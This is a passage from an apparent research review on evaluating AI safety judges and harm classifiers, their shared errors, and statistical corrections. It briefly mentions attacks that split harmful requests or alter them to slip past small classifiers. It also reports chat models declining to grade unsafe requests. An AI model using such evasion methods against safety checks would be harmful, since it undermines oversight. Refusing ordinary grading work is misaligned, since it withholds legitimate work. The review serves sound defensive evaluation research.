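A judge from another developer would avoid self-preference in the strict sense, but it could still miss the same problems as the model that wrote the output. The code results in Pombal and colleagues suggest that related models do. GPT-oss 120B was even more lenient towards its family, which in this study meant GPT-5, than towards itself. Recognising its own text cannot easily explain its leniency towards GPT-5. The two models may make similar mistakes, although GPT-5's bugs may also be harder to find.

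Pombal and colleagues also looked for shared errors among five judges from different families. They selected criteria that every model's output had failed, so the correct verdict was always "failed". The judges tended to pass the same failures. Krippendorff's alpha, which would be about 0 if their errors were unrelated, was 0.31 on 60 verdicts about following instructions and 0.15 on 1,850 about code. This agreement need not come from similarities between the models, since a subtle bug can mislead any judge.

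These shared errors can persist even when judges vote. When the same five judges decided by majority, they were still 4.2 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failed code tests as those of unrelated models. GPT-5's own ratio was much higher, at 20, but it had only one of the five votes. The closest evidence for harm is that Schwinn and colleagues' four classifiers made near-unanimous mistakes on some requests.

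## Can a small classifier trained on harm labels beat a frontier model as judge?

In several comparisons, small classifiers have matched or beaten the leading chat model of their day at labelling harm, but mostly on data that resembled their training data. On other data the chat models usually did better, and in most comparisons from 2026 they match or beat the classifiers. The classifiers are also relevant to the main question, because a model that only outputs labels can judge harm well without ever having to behave safely as an assistant.

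### How developers build a classifier

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how Meta built the first version of its classifier:

1. The developers write a policy. Meta's had six categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and described what counts as unsafe in each. If a user hints at suicide, for example, any reply that doesn't link to appropriate health resources is unsafe, however supportive it is.
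2. They collect requests and answers, and people label them under the policy. Meta took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had an internal Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing answers. Its red team then labelled 13,997 pairs, a quarter of which Meta kept for testing.
3. They train a small model to output the label. Llama Guard reads the policy, the conversation and an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant. The correct output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the violated categories. Meta started from Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and went through the training data about once.
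4. They read off the label's probability. A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it writes one. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as a harm score between 0 and 1.
5. They set a threshold. The classifier flags everything that scores above it. Meta used 0.5 when it compared Llama Guard with GPT-4.

Training works by reducing a loss. For a classifier with two labels, the usual one is

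L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probability that the model gives to "harmful". For a harmful item, the loss is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 2.3 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes cost the most.

During training, Meta also sometimes removed the category that an answer violated from the policy and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply whatever policy it was given. This worked only partly, since a later version of Llama Guard still did badly when Alloula and colleagues gave it an unusual policy.

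### Early results against GPT-4

Three other classifiers followed within seven months. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced one based on Llama 2 13B along with its collection of harmful requests. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 86,759 examples. It has 7 billion parameters, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test with 440 unsafe requests, researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,640 human labels. The table compares each classifier with a GPT-4-class judge.

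| Classifier | Size | Task and data | Classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7B | Harmful answers, Meta's test set | F1 0.884 | GPT-4: 0.801 |
| HarmBench | 13B | Fulfilled requests, HarmBench answers | 93.2% agreement | GPT-4: 88.4% |
| WildGuard | 7B | Harmful answers, XSTest-Resp | F1 0.947 | GPT-4: 0.913 |
| WildGuard | 7B | Refusals, XSTest-Resp | F1 0.928 | GPT-4: 0.981 |
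| SORRY-Bench | 7B | Fulfilled requests, SORRY-Bench answers | κ 0.81 | GPT-4o: 0.79 |

All four classifiers had an advantage because their training data resembled the test data. Llama Guard's test set was a random quarter of the data that Meta's red team had labelled, while GPT-4 was given no labelled examples. Llama Guard also separated harmful from harmless text better than GPT-4 did, even after accounting for their different thresholds. If the test set contained the same share of harm as the whole dataset, Llama Guard's sensitivity (d′) for answers was about 2.3 and GPT-4's was about 1.6. For requests the gap was smaller, 2.3 against 2.0. GPT-4 caught more of the harmful requests (94.7% against 86.4%) but flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

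The HarmBench classifier was trained on labels from GPT-4. The researchers first tuned GPT-4's instructions until its labels agreed closely with people's on about 600 answers, which were also the test set. In each of 15 rounds, they then had GPT-4 and the classifier label thousands of new answers, added the cases on which the two disagreed to the training data, and retrained the classifier. The GPT-4 judge that the classifier beat used another paper's instructions, not the tuned ones, so the result doesn't show that the classifier was more accurate than the GPT-4 judge that supplied its labels.

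Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on XSTest-Resp, a set of answers they had collected themselves. XSTest-Resp builds on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. WildGuard's training data included harmless requests modelled on XSTest's ten categories. The SORRY-Bench judge was trained and tested on different answers to the same 440 requests.

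Classifiers from other projects did much worse on SORRY-Bench. WildGuard had a kappa of 0.61 with the human labels, Llama Guard 2 had 0.39, and a search for refusal phrases had 0.37. Some of the gap comes from a difference in definition, because SORRY-Bench labels whether an answer fulfils the request and Llama Guard labels whether it is unsafe.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several judges on answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time, Llama Guard 2 87.7%, the HarmBench classifier 78.3% and the original Llama Guard 72.0%. The HarmBench classifier had earlier led GPT-4 by about five points, but here it trailed by more than eleven. It wrongly flagged 26.8% of the harmless answers, many of them from XSTest. HarmBench's requests are all harmful, so its classifier was probably trained on few helpful answers to harmless requests.

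### A classifier trained on 300 pairs

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result for a small classifier. They count an answer as harmful only if it contains something unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. A promise to explain how to build a bomb doesn't count as harmful if no explanation follows.

Each harmful request had four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Three of the harmless answers were safe: a refusal, a warning and a suggestion of something better to do. Another three were irrelevant because they answered some other harmful request. The last two were useless. One repeated the request, and the other vaguely agreed to it, for example with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" and nothing after it. The set has more than 3,500 pairs.

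A judge can use any scale, because only the order of its scores matters. For each request, let h be the lowest score that the judge gives to a harmful answer, s its highest score for a safe one, and u its highest score for an irrelevant or useless one. The judge then earns:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| h is no higher than s | 0 |
| h is higher than s but lower than u | 0.5 |
| h is higher than s and equal to u | 0.75 |
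| h is higher than both | 1 |

The final score is the average over all requests. The rule heavily penalizes judges that answer only yes or no, because they get no credit for a request if they miss a single harmful answer. A classifier that caught 87% of harmful answers, with its misses spread at random, would catch all four harmful answers for only 57% of requests.

The table shows the overall score and three of the partial scores. Each partial score measures how well a judge ranked the harmful answers above one kind of harmless answer. All the prompted judges used GPT-4o.

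| Judge | Type | Overall | Refusals | Irrelevant answers | Vague assent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmClassifier | Classifier, 7B | 0.896 | 0.934 | 0.909 | 0.967 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | Word overlap | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.976 |
| HarmJudge | Prompted | 0.786 | 0.949 | 0.887 | 0.679 |
| METEOR | Word overlap | 0.765 | 0.993 | 0.723 | 0.938 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | Prompted | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
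| JailbreakBench instructions | Prompted | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.793 | 0.506 |
| GPTFuzzer | Classifier | 0.613 | 0.825 | 0.414 | 0.688 |
| PAIR instructions | Prompted | 0.507 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.086 |
| HarmBench | Classifier, 13B | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.754 | 0.299 |
| WildGuard | Classifier, 7B | 0.430 | 0.577 | 0.297 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Classifier, 12B | 0.392 | 0.533 | 0.270 | 0.331 |
| Llama Guard | Classifier, 7B | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.204 |

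The prompted judges were good at ranking harmful answers above refusals but poor at recognising that vague agreement to help is harmless. Unclear instructions explain only part of this. Under the JailbreakBench instructions, an answer that merely agrees to help is safe, yet GPT-4o gave such answers an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. For a request about stealing a neighbour's puppy, it gave the maximum score to an answer that promised a guide without providing one, and only 0.67 to an answer that presented actual methods as an "academic exploration".

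Yang and colleagues document this failure but do not establish its cause. GPT-4o may treat willingness to help as a sign of harm, much as the judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treated an apology as a sign of safety. Another possible cause is that the assent opened a longer answer that the researchers had cut short, so a judge might reasonably have assumed that the rest was harmful. The older classifiers had the same weakness, and WildGuard's scores imply that it flagged nearly every vague assent.

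Simple word counting did better than every existing judge. ROUGE-1, a measure that researchers have long used to evaluate summaries, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference text, which here was a known harmful answer to the same request:

recall = (reference words that also appear in the answer) / (all words in the reference)

The best version first reduced words to their stems, so that "steal" and "stealing" match. A ten-word reply agreeing to help can cover at most a tenth of a 100-word reference, so it scores low whatever it promises. The refusals were one sentence long, so length alone may explain much of the method's success. The method did less well on irrelevant answers, which are as long as harmful ones. It also needs a harmful answer to every request in advance, which someone filtering live conversations doesn't have.

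Yang and colleagues then tried to improve both kinds of judge. They built HarmJudge by writing their three criteria into instructions for GPT-4o, and HarmClassifier by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on just 300 pairs with almost the same instructions. Two hundred of the pairs contained the answers with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores in a larger pool. They converted these scores into labels between 0 and 1 and used them as targets in the loss. Humans labeled the other hundred pairs, marking half of them harmful.

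### Does the result hold up?

HarmClassifier's lead over HarmJudge comes almost entirely from ranking harmful answers above responses that vaguely agree to help. HarmJudge, which is GPT-4o with the same criteria, was slightly better at ranking harmful answers above refusals (0.949 against 0.934) and above repetitions of the request (0.964 against 0.936). A researcher who counts any agreement to help as a failure of the tested model would have little reason to prefer the classifier.

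The classifier also had training suited to this test. Its 300 training requests came from SafeRLHF, one of the benchmark's sources, though none of them appeared in the benchmark itself. Two-thirds of its labels came from the ROUGE measure that had already done best on the benchmark. The comparison model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Yang and colleagues give no score for Qwen2.5 7B before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning helped.

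The researchers ran one test outside their own benchmark, using HarmBench's human-labelled answers. HarmClassifier agreed with the human labels 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for HarmBench's own classifier and 80.6% for Llama Guard 4. The gap between the first two is only two or three answers in 600. The test included no prompted frontier model, so the evidence that HarmClassifier beats one comes only from the researchers' own benchmark.

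### Comparisons from 2026

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller classifiers, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority verdicts of seven judges. These classifiers are encoders, which read a whole text at once and output a score instead of generating text. The researchers tested them on answers to requests from two benchmarks that were not in the training data.

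The table includes false-alarm rates and d′ calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | F1 | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, AILuminate instructions | 0.77 | 79% | 1.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, SORRY-Bench instructions | 0.71 | 89% | 3.2% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 0.62 | 51% | 0.7% | 2.5 |
| Encoder, 150M | 0.55 | 58% | 2.4% | 2.2 |
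| Encoder, 400M | 0.45 | 85% | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 0.39 | 34% | 2.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general instructions | 0.32 | 99% | 21% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, StrongREJECT instructions | 0.29 | 90% | 22% | 2.1 |

The 150M encoder easily beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on F1, and Jeon and colleagues list this among its successes. But Haiku with general instructions had the highest d′ in the table, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. Haiku's threshold was too low for a test in which only about 5% of items counted as harmful, so it flagged far too many. Three of the four prompted chat models, under at least one set of instructions, separated harmful from harmless items better than the encoders did, and the fourth, Llama 3.3 70B, did about as well as the encoders.

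These results depend on labels that are doubtful. Jeon and colleagues state that the labels describe the requests, not the answers. If so, a judge that correctly passed a refusal to a harmful request would be marked wrong. But the benchmarks consist mostly of hazardous requests, so it is surprising that only 5% of the items are labelled harmful. Two of the prompted judges also used instructions from the benchmarks in the test, which may have helped them.

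The encoders' clearest advantage is speed. On the same hardware, the smaller one processed about 245 conversations per second and Llama Guard 4 about 1.3. The encoders' main weakness was against attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, because they were given only the last exchange. The smaller encoder missed about half of these harmful cases, but the larger one missed only 12%.

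Wan and colleagues had better labels, though they came from one person and only 48 answers were harmful. GPT-4o with explicit criteria had a kappa of 0.81, Llama Guard 3 had 0.79 and HarmBench's classifier had 0.65. Llama Guard 3 had a slightly higher d′ than GPT-4o, about 3.6 against 3.3, because it missed only 3 harmful answers and GPT-4o missed 9. With so few harmful answers, the two are effectively tied. GPT-4o's kappa fell to between 0.65 and 0.76 with three other sets of instructions.

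In the study by Kumar and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 5 but lost to two other chat models.

Frontier models also resist some attacks that defeat a small classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), frontier models flagged between 49% and 96% of harmful requests that attackers had altered specifically to fool a small classifier, so the comparison favors the frontier models.

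Classifiers have therefore largely lost the advantage they had in 2023 and 2024 on unfamiliar data, where Schwinn and colleagues also found them unreliable. It is less clear whether they still have an advantage on data like their training data, because none of these 2026 studies trained a classifier on human labels from one dataset and compared it with a current frontier model on that dataset.

### How fine-tuned judges age

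A classifier learns from answers by the models available when it was trained, and later models may write differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics and general-knowledge problems with known answers. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%.

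They then fine-tuned three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model and had to pick the correct one. To measure ageing, the researchers trained judges on answers by the older models and calculated

change = (accuracy on newer models' answers) − (accuracy on older models' answers)

In mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points for all three judges under all three training methods. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

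The mismatch between training and test data seems to matter more than any extra difficulty in judging newer answers. In eight of the nine cases, judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. These judges also remained usable on older answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of judges trained on older answers.

Developers don't need to train a new judge from scratch to handle newer answers. When Singh and colleagues continued training the old judges on newer answers, the drop shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and to less than one point for the other two judges.

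Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar questions than on newer answers. Most judges were 2 to 10 points less accurate on questions absent from their training, even when the answers came from the same models. This is a reason to discount the early wins of the SORRY-Bench and HarmBench judges, which were trained and tested on the same requests.

The study did not involve harm, and classifiers that judge harm may age differently. Stronger models may make subtler errors in proofs, but their harmful answers may be more detailed and so easier to recognise. Still, there are signs of a similar problem with harm classifiers. Yang and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier, WildGuard and Llama Guard often passed harmful answers that presented their content as a warning or a lesson, and they recommend training on more varied attacks. The study also did not test whether a prompted model ages less, but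 a user can at least replace a prompted judge with a newer model without collecting new labels.

### Does a good judge need to be a safe assistant?

An encoder cannot answer a request for bomb-making instructions, so it has no harmlessness to measure, but it can still judge harm fairly well. SORRY-Bench reports that BERT, a small encoder from 2018, reached a kappa of 0.75 with human labels after fine-tuning, not far below GPT-4o's 0.79. Latent Guard also separates judging harm from behaving harmlessly, since it detects harm from a model's activations.

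Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may produce unethical or unsafe language if someone uses it as a chatbot, mainly because Meta did not give it safety training for that use. It still beat GPT-4 on Meta's test.

*SORRY-Bench* also allows a small test of the main question, because six of its judges answered the unsafe requests themselves. The table lists these six from most to least harmless, with their kappa as judges before and after fine-tuning on the same human labels.

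| Model | Unsafe requests fulfilled | κ, prompted | κ, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0.534 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 0.544 | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 0.390 | 0.808 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0.789 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 0.715 | 0.825 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0.539 | 0.810 |

Before fine-tuning, the rank correlation between harmlessness and agreement with people was −0.37, but with only six models this is indistinguishable from zero. The two best judges were the largest open model and GPT-4o, and neither was among the three safest models. After fine-tuning, the differences between the judges nearly disappeared. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B judged equally well, although Mistral had fulfilled almost four times as many unsafe requests.

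The evidence is limited because the judges had to recognise whether an answer fulfilled a request, which is narrower than recognising harm. Some of the "unsafe" requests were for things like legal advice, and the fulfilment rates came from one of the judges, the fine-tuned Mistral. But these problems seem unlikely to hide a strong link between a model's conduct and how well it can learn to judge.

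The researchers also tried pretrained models without safety training, giving them a few worked examples. Pretrained Mistral 7B had a kappa of 0.71, while its chat version reached 0.60 at best without fine-tuning. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.64 and 0.54. Llama 3 8B did better in its chat version, with 0.39 against 0.22 for the pretrained one. Some chat versions scored far below zero under certain instructions because they reacted to the unsafe request and declined to judge, which the researchers counted as disagreement. The pretrained and chat versions differ in more than safety training, but a model doesn't need that training to judge fairly well.

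A defender of the link between harmlessness and judging could reply that these classifiers learned their judgement from careful labellers, whose own values might still matter. GPT-4, a safety-trained model, labelled the HarmBench classifier's training data and helped to filter WildGuard's. The encoders learned from seven judges, most of them safety-trained chat models. People supplied the labels for Llama Guard and SORRY-Bench, and they applied a written policy. Even HarmClassifier's word-overlap labels depended on reference answers already known to be harmful.

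Someone has to recognise harm before a classifier can learn to, but that does not mean the labeller must be harmless. The labeller has to apply the policy accurately, and OpenAI's helpful-only grader did that well enough to train a safer model. If labels from safety-trained models produced better classifiers than labels from equally capable helpful-only models, that would suggest the labeller's own harmlessness matters, but none of these studies compared the two.

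## How should a safety judge be chosen and its errors corrected?

A judge's errors do the most damage when its error rates differ between the models being tested. For example, 10% of model A's answers might be harmful and 15% of model B's. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers from either model, but it catches 90% of A's harmful answers and only 50% of B's because it misreads B's style. It therefore reports a harmful-answer rate of 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8% for A and 0.50 × 15% + 0.02 × 85% = 9.2% for B, so B looks safer even though more of its answers are harmful.

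### Correcting the reported rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests that give some wrong results. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is also called the false-alarm rate. The correction recovers the true rates of 10% for A, from (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), and 15% for B, from (9.2 − 2) / (50 − 2).

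This correction works only if researchers measure recall separately for each model. If they used a shared recall of 70%, they would get 12.9% for A and 10.6% for B, which would keep the wrong ranking and widen the gap. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number, so it cannot reverse a wrong ranking.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can reuse a judge's error rates if its verdicts depend only on whether an answer is good, and not, for example, on who wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where that condition failed badly. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7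 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind. Correcting each model separately brought the estimated gap close to zero, but with a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points.

Correcting only for false alarms is not enough either. Schwinn and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but ignores missed harm. In the example, this would give 9% for A and 7.5% for B, so B would still look safer.

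### How many answers people have to label

Recall and the false-positive rate are themselves estimates, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give its variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + π²r(1 − r)/m + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/k] / (r − f)²

Here q is the reported rate among n judged answers, π is the corrected rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. People have labelled m harmful answers and k harmless ones to estimate r and f.

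The table shows what this means if the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model and people label another 200 from each. The margins are in percentage points, at 95% confidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reported rate | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Corrected, shared recall of 70% | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| Corrected, each model's own recall | 10% | 15% |
| Margin of that correction | ±3.4 | ±7.7 |
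| Margin from the 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 | ±4.9 |
| Margin from combining both | ±2.6 | ±4.2 |

For B, the corrected rate is less certain than the share of harmful answers among the 200 that people labelled. The sample has only about 30 harmful answers for estimating the judge's recall, and dividing by 0.48 (recall minus the false-positive rate) roughly doubles every error. A researcher would do better to use the human labels alone than to correct this judge's results in this way.

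The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts for the difference between the judge's rate on the labelled answers and its rate on the rest. It gives a poor judge little weight. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 15 points, was too high.

When harm is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mainly because the study that measured those errors included only 32 women without HIV.

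*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and detected only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The paper points out that when such a judge flags nothing, the reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the cases.

### Comparing candidate judges

The bottom of the correction formula, recall minus the false-positive rate, is known as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, because if a judge's error rates are the same for every model,

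reported difference = J × true difference

A judge with a J of 0.6 would shrink a true 10-point gap to 6 points. In one of their examples, two judges labelled 1,000 answers, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy and F1, but the first has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and d′ (about 1.8 against 1.6).

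In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J. Choosing by accuracy found the best judge in 68% of comparisons, and choosing by F1 did in 62%. But the simulation gave each judge the same error rates for every model, so it left out the differences in error rates that caused A and B to be misranked.

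The judge with the higher J can also be the wrong choice when harm is very rare. Judge P, the strict judge in the earlier example with 1,000 responses, has a J of 0.85, and the lenient judge Q has a J of 0.59. But P's false alarms add so much noise that it would need about 2.6 times as many answers as Q to distinguish a model that is harmful 1% of the time from one that is harmful 2% of the time.

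### Do panels of judges help?

A panel of judges can cancel out opposing biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built one from Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus and let the majority decide. Llama and Claude had roughly equal and opposite biases about the order of the answers, and Command R Plus was hard to mislead in other ways. Irrelevant features affected this panel less than a panel of the larger models from all five families or a panel of the smaller models. But apologies and the order of the answers still influenced its verdicts.

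The apology problem arose because no panel member had a strong bias against apologies to balance the others. Command R had one, but it wasn't on the panel. The researchers also chose the members using the same tests they later used to evaluate the panel, which probably makes the panel look better than it is.

Schwinn and colleagues had less success with four fine-tuned classifiers. Even the classifiers' average score showed no clear correlation with human ratings of Llama 3.1 8B's answers. The classifiers' mistakes also overlapped. Three of the four were each right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged, compared with 51% to 59% overall. The sample contained few answers that were easy to judge, so a panel may do better in ordinary use.

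Frontier models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much with

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. With ρ at 0.60, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individually they averaged 71%.

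Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right appears to make the same error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used stronger labels, with 100 people judging each item, but the task was to decide how two sentences relate logically, not whether something is harmful. The nine models provided about 2.2 judges' worth of information. On the main test, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 67.5% for the average model. On two other tests, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. A panel is therefore mostly useful when you don't know which judge is best, and a modest set of human labels can help identify it.

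Even fully independent judges would not fix the comparison of A and B. If three such judges each caught half of B's harmful answers, their majority vote would still catch half. It would catch 97% of A's and raise almost no false alarms. The panel would therefore report harmful-answer rates of 9.8% for A and 7.6% for B, wrongly rating A as more harmful by a wider margin than a single judge does.

### How stable are rankings?

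Judges can disagree about many individual answers and still rank models in nearly the same order. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, tested 18 models on 879 Bengali prompts and had both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge all 15,822 responses. The two judges had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 on whether a response was at least partly harmful, but their rankings of the models correlated at 0.98.

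This is good evidence that the choice between those two judges hardly affects which models look broadly safe. The models' harmful-response rates ranged from about 4% to 90%, so most were too far apart for moderate errors to reorder them. But it is weaker evidence about models with similar rates. With 18 models, the correlation would still be 0.98 if one judge's ranking swapped the other's first and second models, third and fourth, and so on down the list.

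Judges can also disagree much more about some models than others. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of attacks spread over several messages, two recent judges differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two judges that miss the same half of B's harmful answers can agree perfectly and both rank B as safer than A. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and still wrong on 9% of them. In the Bengali study, Claude agreed less with people than with Gemini. On a sample of 300 responses, Claude's kappa was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.56 with another. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.59, so some of the disagreement comes from borderline cases rather than mistakes by Claude.

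Correlation with human ratings can also hide errors. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tests the safety of models that handle both text and images, reports a correlation of 0.96 between the average scores of three judges and those of three people. The correlation would be the same if the three judges had rated every answer one point more harmful.

Disagreement between judges also needs investigating. Llama Guard 4 had a kappa of 0.01 with Claude on the Bengali responses. Islam and colleagues attribute this to a difference in threshold, because Llama Guard flagged about as many responses as Claude put in its most harmful category. But if Llama Guard had flagged the same responses, kappa would have been about 0.27. It must have flagged largely different ones, so changing the threshold would not fix the disagreement.

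Some researchers keep only the cases on which judges agree. Jeon and colleagues used seven judges whose agreement was weak (0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several raters). They dropped every answer that one to four judges called harmful. This gives cleaner labels but removes many of the difficult answers, on which candidate judges are most likely to differ.

### Checks before choosing a judge

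1. Have several people label the same small batch under a written definition of harm. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people labelled 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two narrower judgements behind it, which showed where the definition was unclear.
2. Label answers from every model in the comparison, including answers that no judge has flagged, since only those can reveal missed harm. The MLCommons set has 859 responses from 12 systems, or about 72 each. If a quarter of a system's responses were harmful, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of about 23 points either way.
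3. Calculate recall, the false-positive rate and J for each tested model, with margins. If J is low, or differs clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.
4. Change things that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers or an added apology, and then change the policy, which should. Repeating the test is also worthwhile. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study when they ran the same test again, even with randomness turned down to zero.
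5. Check answers from the judge's own family separately, and count the cases it declines to grade.
6. Test the chosen judge on new labels, because the best of several candidates on one sample is partly the luckiest. When people recheck labels, they should include some cases where they agreed with the judge. The researchers behind *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), whose three-judge system agreed with people on 89% of 600 answers, rechecked every disagreement. That can't reveal mistakes that people and judges share.

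Once people have labelled enough answers to measure a candidate judge's errors directly, the candidate's own safety record should count for very little. The record can suggest what to look for, since a very cautious model may flag too many answers or decline to grade, but these checks would show both problems.

Someone who has no labels yet should weigh a candidate judge's measured accuracy on similar answers, under a similar definition of harm, more heavily than how safely it behaves. Requiring a good safety record would have ruled out the helpful-only model that OpenAI used as a grader, and perhaps DeepSeek V3.2, although both graded well.
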